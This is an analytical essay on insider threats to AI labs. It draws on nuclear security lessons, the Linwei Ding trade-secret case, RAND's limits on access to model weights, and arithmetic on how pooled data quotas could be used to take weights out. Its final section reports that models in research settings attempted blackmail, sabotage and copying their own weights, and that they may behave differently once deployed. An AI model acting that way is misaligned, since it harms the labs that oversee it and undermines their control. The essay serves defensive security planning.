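AI companies have similar incentives when a security test decides whether they can release a model. A company whose own staff schedule the test, choose the targets and grade the results could fool itself without anyone intending to cheat. Bunn and Sagan advise making tests independent and keeping the people being tested from learning the details in advance.

Pressure to ship is the most obvious reason for a lab to bend its rules. An alert that fires whenever engineers move a large file during a training run will annoy people with a deadline, and someone may switch it off, intending to turn it back on later. Labs don't always put the deadline first, though. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

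Bunn and Sagan also recommend scrapping useless rules, since people who ignore one silly rule may start to ignore sensible ones. They quote an estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. The advice doesn't depend on that number, which looks more like an experienced person's guess than a measurement. It applies well to research labs, where people are used to sharing work freely and will want a reason for any rule that stops them.

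### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee. He took documents about the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models, but not model weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding began uploading files in May 2022, shortly before a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, while still working for Google.

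Google had several chances to notice. The table draws on the indictment and the account in The Wire China, whose reporter attended the trial in January 2026.

| Warning sign | Why it didn't stop him |
|---|---|
| Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over a year | He first pasted the contents into a notes app, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for |
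| Ding's badge opened doors in California while he was in China | An intern was scanning it for him, and she testified that colleagues commonly did this for each other |
| Ding's laptop was connecting from China at the same time | Google collected both kinds of record so that it could compare them, but nobody picked up the mismatch |
| Ding uploaded more files in December 2023 | Google noticed, but an investigator accepted his signed statement that he had deleted them, and closed the case |

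The investigator spoke to Ding by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California. Ding was sitting in a dark room because he was in China, where it was one in the morning. He said he had no other job and no plans to leave. Three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his records and found the earlier uploads. It could have found them on 8 December if the investigator had looked back further than the latest files.

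In the badge scanning, a broken rule (lesson 8) hid a warning sign (lesson 3). Google had told employees to return to the office after the pandemic, and some got round the rule by scanning each other's badges. Once that was normal, a request to scan an absent colleague's badge no longer looked suspicious. The intern said that Ding never told her he was raising money for a company.

In Google's defence, its security staff had to find a few signs in a great deal of data. One logging system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events. Collecting more data would probably not have helped. Google would have done better to check a few revealing combinations properly, such as an employee's badge being used in California while their laptop was in China.

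In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit.

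Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced in September to one year less a day in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

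Ding's lawyers said the files were notes for his own career and that much of the technology was already public. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If such a disorganized theft could go undetected at Google for a year and a half, a careful thief working for a state might well have escaped notice altogether.

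### People who mean well

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died. Investigators blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. They said he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in a vaccine he had helped to develop. Bunn and Sagan argue that he probably didn't intend to kill, because he could have killed far more people if he had wanted to.

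Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Bunn and Sagan say only that the best available evidence points to Ivins. The case is therefore safer as an illustration of lesson 9 than as proof of it.

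Bunn and Sagan also give smaller examples of insiders whom a search for foreign agents would have missed. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to show the need for better security and in the hope of a reward. John Deutch, while director of the CIA, kept highly classified files on a computer connected to the internet.

An employee of an AI lab could, like Savchuk, set out to expose weak security, in this case by copying the model's weights. Another could leak them out of a belief that powerful models should belong to everyone. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on an over-enthusiastic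 employee of a customer. The public knows too little about either leaker to say which warning signs anyone missed. Both models leaked through people outside the lab, but partners with access are insiders too.

Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, so a leaker's good intentions do not limit the harm. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can disclose the danger with test results, emails and testimony, without leaking the weights. Publishing the weights would add nothing to the argument and would give everyone a model the employee believes is dangerous.

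### Dissent and disloyalty

Many people at the leading labs now seriously object to what their employers are doing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

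A crude insider-threat programme would flag many of these people because they are unhappy with management, they have strong principles, and some of them talk to reporters. There is a security reason to pay attention to them, since one of them might decide that only a leak would stop a disaster. Hasan and Mobley both said things that were warning signs, and their colleagues were wrong to ignore those remarks.

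Monitoring staff for disloyalty can also make a lab less secure. Bunn and Sagan say that disgruntled employees are less likely to report odd behaviour or look for weaknesses. Staff who think a complaint will be recorded in a security file will keep quiet about safety problems, and probably about unlocked doors. The Guide instead advises managers to set up complaint processes that visibly lead to action, stop bosses from bullying staff, and reward people who find vulnerabilities. Bunn and Sagan admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of serious theft, so the security benefit of these measures is uncertain. A complaint process also won't satisfy someone who thinks the company should stop training models, unless the company is willing to consider stopping.

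OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. He had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers and the company had held the memo against him. OpenAI denied that raising concerns led to his dismissal. Whoever was right, colleagues who had found security flaws may have become less willing to report them.

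The law protects some of these people. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. Neither law covers giving secrets to a journalist, so sources like those Mills spoke to are in a weak position.

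Labs could reduce the conflict by investigating people's actions rather than their opinions. Every warning sign in Ding's case was an act: copying files, faking his attendance, hiding a second job. Words should count as warning signs when they amount to a threat, as Mobley's arguably did, or when someone talks about taking the weights. Wanting slower AI development or calling the chief executive reckless should not count. The people who receive safety complaints should also be separate from those who investigate insiders, and neither group should search the logs to find out who complained. If the security team needs to investigate someone who recently raised a concern, a reviewer outside that person's management chain should approve it first.

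## Limiting what a trusted person can do

If vetting and colleagues both miss a thief, the damage depends on how much that person can take. Four of Bunn and Sagan's lessons apply here: insiders may conspire (lesson 4), any single safeguard can fail (5), insiders may know how the safeguards work (7), and an organisation should prepare for a theft it fails to prevent (10).

### Assuming that staff will steal

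Bunn and Glynn (2013) interviewed security managers at casinos and drug makers for *Preventing Insider Theft*, looking for measures that nuclear sites could copy. Both industries expect some theft by staff and design for it. Bunn and Glynn suggest constant video of vaults and of anyone handling nuclear material, frequent stocktaking, and a signature from everyone who touches the material. They also suggest extending the rule that two people must be present, rewarding staff who pay attention to security, and keeping shared records of incidents.

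Most of these measures apply to everyone, so managers don't have to decide who seems disloyal. That would suit an AI lab with many foreign staff and many open critics of management. But we can learn from interviews only which measures security managers use and believe in, not how many thefts each one prevents.

Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, repeat the study's caveat that a casino or drug company may decide that stopping small thefts costs more than it saves, but a nuclear site can't. An AI lab is somewhere in between. RAND doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights would be much use to a thief, though it warns that this could change. A lab can probably tolerate small leaks if it keeps track of how much has leaked in total.

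### RAND's limits on access to weights

At SL3, RAND recommends four main restrictions:

- The lab keeps the weights in a few central places, and staff can't make copies of their own.
- Staff use the weights through software that doesn't let them read the whole file.
- At least two people approve any change to sensitive code, such as the code that controls access to the weights. A full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.
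- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

The second restriction would change daily work the most. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights, and anyone with full access can copy them.

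The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab limits access to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The figures of 100, 50 and 20 are therefore best read as informed judgments, and nobody has measured how the risk changes with the number of people who have access.

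### When several insiders work together

In 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service said it had stopped a group of insiders from stealing nuclear material at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities. The target was 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The public accounts didn't include the type of material, which Bunn learned from an official at the atomic energy ministry in 2000. The security service was claiming credit, which is a reason for some doubt, but the ministry's own head of material accounting also discussed the attempt, and the ministry had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

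Nuclear security experts mostly discount the threat of insiders conspiring. Bunn and a colleague surveyed experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group of insiders, and only a few called such a conspiracy even "somewhat credible".

The record of past crimes suggests that they are too relaxed, although the 10 percent of cases in the 1990 RAND database that involved groups amounts to only about six crimes. According to Camp and Williams, the most common inside helpers in the 23 heists that Sandia studied were people who had been coerced, like the managers at the Northern Bank. So two insiders can defeat a rule that requires both of them without trusting each other or even knowing that the other is involved.

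Bunn and Sagan advise using "red teams", people who play the attacker, to work out what a small group could do. The following example shows how this can change the numbers for an AI lab.

For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting the total output to, for example, 1 percent of the model's size per year. For a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes, or GB), that is 10 GB. RAND also suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts.

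These suggestions conflict for a model of this size. One researcher who used the full quota would take 12 GB in a year, slightly over the total limit. Fifty researchers would take 600 GB, which is 60 times the limit and more than half the model. Their combined quotas would equal the total limit only if the model were about 60 TB.

A thief may not need the whole file either. RAND points out that a compressed copy can still perform well, and that part of a model might be dangerous. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size, which is 100 GB for this model.

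| People pooling quotas of 1 GB a month | Time to take 1,000 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 8 years |
| 5 | 17 years | 20 months |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |

A model stolen over eight years would be badly out of date by the end, so the quota works well against one person but much less well against five. A conspiracy of fifty people is hard to imagine, but one person who gained control of fifty accounts could do the same damage.

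A lab can fix this by enforcing a single limit on the total amount of data everyone sends out. At SL4, RAND recommends building such a limit into the hardware for all continuous connections out of the protected area, and gives 5 percent a year as an example. For this model, that would be 50 GB a year, so conspirators would need two years to take 100 GB, however many of them there were.

The drawback is that honest researchers share the same limit. If fifty of them shared 10 GB a year, each would get about 17 MB a month. The experts disagreed heatedly about such limits: some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

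Conspirators can also approve each other's requests. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a code change takes effect, so that other people can see it and block it. Guards and electronic systems should also stop any one or two people from reaching the protected machines without further approval. To protect algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. A lab could also assign reviewers at random, so that a thief couldn't choose a friend.

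### Seals that anyone could open

Nuclear sites put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. In 2001 Roger Johnston, a specialist in security weaknesses, published a study of 120 types of seal in common use. Testers defeated all 120 without leaving signs that the usual inspections would catch. They needed about five minutes on average and used materials from hardware shops. Some high-tech seals did worse than simpler ones when used as they are in the field.

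Radiation monitors can perform just as badly. A manufacturer once gave a security expert from Livermore a radioactive sample that it was confident its monitor would detect. The expert carried the sample through five times, and the monitor missed it three times. This is an anecdote with only five trials. The seal study is much stronger evidence that a safeguard people trust may never have been seriously tested.

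Bunn and Sagan recommend defence in depth. If three safeguards each missed one theft in ten, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss only one in a thousand. But an administrator who could switch off all three would face no real barrier.

RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should still protect the weights after every other layer has failed. Testers check each one separately, and a failure of any layer counts as a failure of the whole system. The numbers rise mainly because powerful states have many undisclosed software flaws to exploit. Against insiders, having different people control the layers probably matters more than the number of layers.

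Security layers also have to cover every route to the weights. RAND gives the example of a well-protected system with a second, less secure copy of the weights elsewhere, which a thief would take instead.

### Robert Hanssen

Many people in nuclear security trained as engineers, and engineers usually protect against accidents. Unlike an earthquake, an insider can study the building before acting. Bunn and Sagan's main example of such an insider is Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst convicted in 2001 on fifteen counts of espionage.

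Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for spies, so he could follow its methods and react to them. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. When he felt close to being caught, he changed how he contacted the Russians. He also avoided job moves that would have required a lie detector test.

Linwei Ding used a simpler trick of the same kind when he got round Google's monitoring with a notes app. Lesson 7 advises finding such tricks before a thief does. To look for them, RAND recommends that, starting at SL3, a skilled outside team be given employee credentials and full access to the system's design.

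RAND's SL4 recommendations add monitoring systems that most employees can't see and treat details of how the weights are protected as sensitive. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* likewise advises labs to describe their insider safeguards to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a thief.

Secrecy would not have stopped Hanssen, because he would have been among the people told. Records that nobody can alter are a better defence against such an insider. For SL4, RAND recommends hardware that prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs. A lab could also record every search of its investigation files and have someone outside the security team check the record. A security engineer who kept looking up their own name would stand out.

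### How far uranium resembles model weights

Uranium and model weights are both valuable, dangerous in the wrong hands, and accessible to some employees. The table compares them on the properties that matter most for theft, and also includes the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied.

| | HEU | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner loses | The material itself | Nothing physical | Nothing physical |
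| What the thief still needs | A weapon design and the skill to build it | Computers to run the model | Computers, data and skilled researchers |
| How much has to leave | Kilograms | Perhaps hundreds of gigabytes | Sometimes a few sentences |
| Whether recovery is possible | Yes, if someone finds it | Not reliably, because copies may exist elsewhere | No |

A nuclear site can discover that uranium is missing by weighing its stock. Stealing model weights leaves the original file intact, so a lab can't detect the theft by taking inventory. It has to record who used the weights, how many copies exist and how much data left its systems. The nuclear site's advantage is smaller in practice, because nuclear accounting has missed thefts of bulk material.

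Stolen weights are also easier to use than stolen HEU, because a thief can start running the model almost at once instead of having to build a weapon. RAND cited estimates that GPT-4, a leading model from 2023, cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent to run for about 750 words of output. The thief could also copy the weights for any number of buyers, whereas a kilogram of uranium can only be sold once.

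The defender's main advantage is the size of the models. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, and a narrow connection can make copying it out very slow, so RAND's limits could work. But RAND admits that the approach may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

Algorithmic insights don't have this protection, since they can leak in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs the means to train a model with it. To a rival lab that has those means, the idea may be worth more than the weights, because it can improve several generations of models.

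A data limit does little to stop a thief who can remember the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend dividing the knowledge into compartments, so that no employee knows everything. At their highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That would hinder researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. Conspirators from different compartments could still combine what they know.

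The nuclear comparison works best for access controls and worst for detecting a loss. It also applies much better to model weights than to ideas.

### Preparing for a theft

Bunn and Sagan illustrate lesson 10 with the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. No insider was involved, but the accident shows how an organisation can convince itself that it doesn't need to prepare. In 2010, officials in Niigata, another Japanese prefecture with a nuclear plant, planned a drill for an earthquake combined with a nuclear accident. The national nuclear safety agency warned that the drill would alarm residents unnecessarily, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The response plan at Fukushima reportedly described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable".

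AI labs could be similarly tempted not to rehearse their response to a theft of model weights. News of a rehearsal might worry investors, customers and regulators, and a lab that had told everyone its weights were safe might find it awkward to hold one.

Even well-prepared responders can do less after a theft than after a reactor accident. Operators can restore power and cool a reactor, but stolen uranium could be anywhere. Bunn and Sagan mention efforts to catch smugglers and an American campaign to ship highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms that need chemical processing before use in a bomb. RAND says that planning for stolen model weights is important, but its 2024 report doesn't cover it beyond general advice on responding to security breaches.

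The best time to stop a theft of weights is probably while it is still going on. If a thief needs twenty months to copy the weights, a lab that notices after five can cut the connection before the thief has a useful copy. Somebody on duty must have the authority to do that, even if it interrupts an expensive training run. Encryption could also make a stolen file useless, much as stolen uranium is harder to use if it needs processing. At SL4, RAND recommends keeping the decryption key inside secure hardware, so that an employee who copied the encrypted file couldn't open it.

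Once a thief has a working copy, the lab can only try to reduce the harm. It could warn governments and likely targets about what the model can do. If the model is good at hacking, the most useful step may be to fix the software flaws it can find. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Someone who steals the model can't use any flaws that these partners have fixed. Fixing flaws works far better before a theft than after it, and there is no obvious equivalent for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

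### AI agents as insiders

Some researchers want organisations to treat AI agents, which carry out tasks with access like an employee's, as insiders. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply ideas from personnel security to them, and Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, urge the US government to extend its insider programmes to AI models. In research settings, models have attempted blackmail, sabotage and copying their own weights, though this doesn't establish that they would do so in ordinary use. The lessons on limiting access apply well to agents because they don't depend on why an insider causes harm. Lesson 4 may matter even more for agents, since a lab can run many copies of one agent, and a quota for each copy would fail just as a quota for each person fails against a group. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different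 vendors to check each other, which should help if copies of one model share the same faults. They also note that an agent's training data may include every published insider case, which makes lesson 7 relevant.

The lessons about grievances and coercion apply less well to AI agents. An AI agent has no debts, criminal friends or family to threaten, and prison is unlikely to deter it. Martin and Mercer offer some loose equivalents, such as checking what data a model was trained on or watching for changes in its behaviour after an update. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, but a lab can put a model through thousands of tests that no employee would tolerate, and can withdraw it without a disciplinary hearing. Relying on those tests alone would repeat the mistake described in lesson 2, because a model may behave differently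 once it is in use. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also recommend continuous monitoring, and controls that would prevent harm even if both the tests and the monitoring failed.
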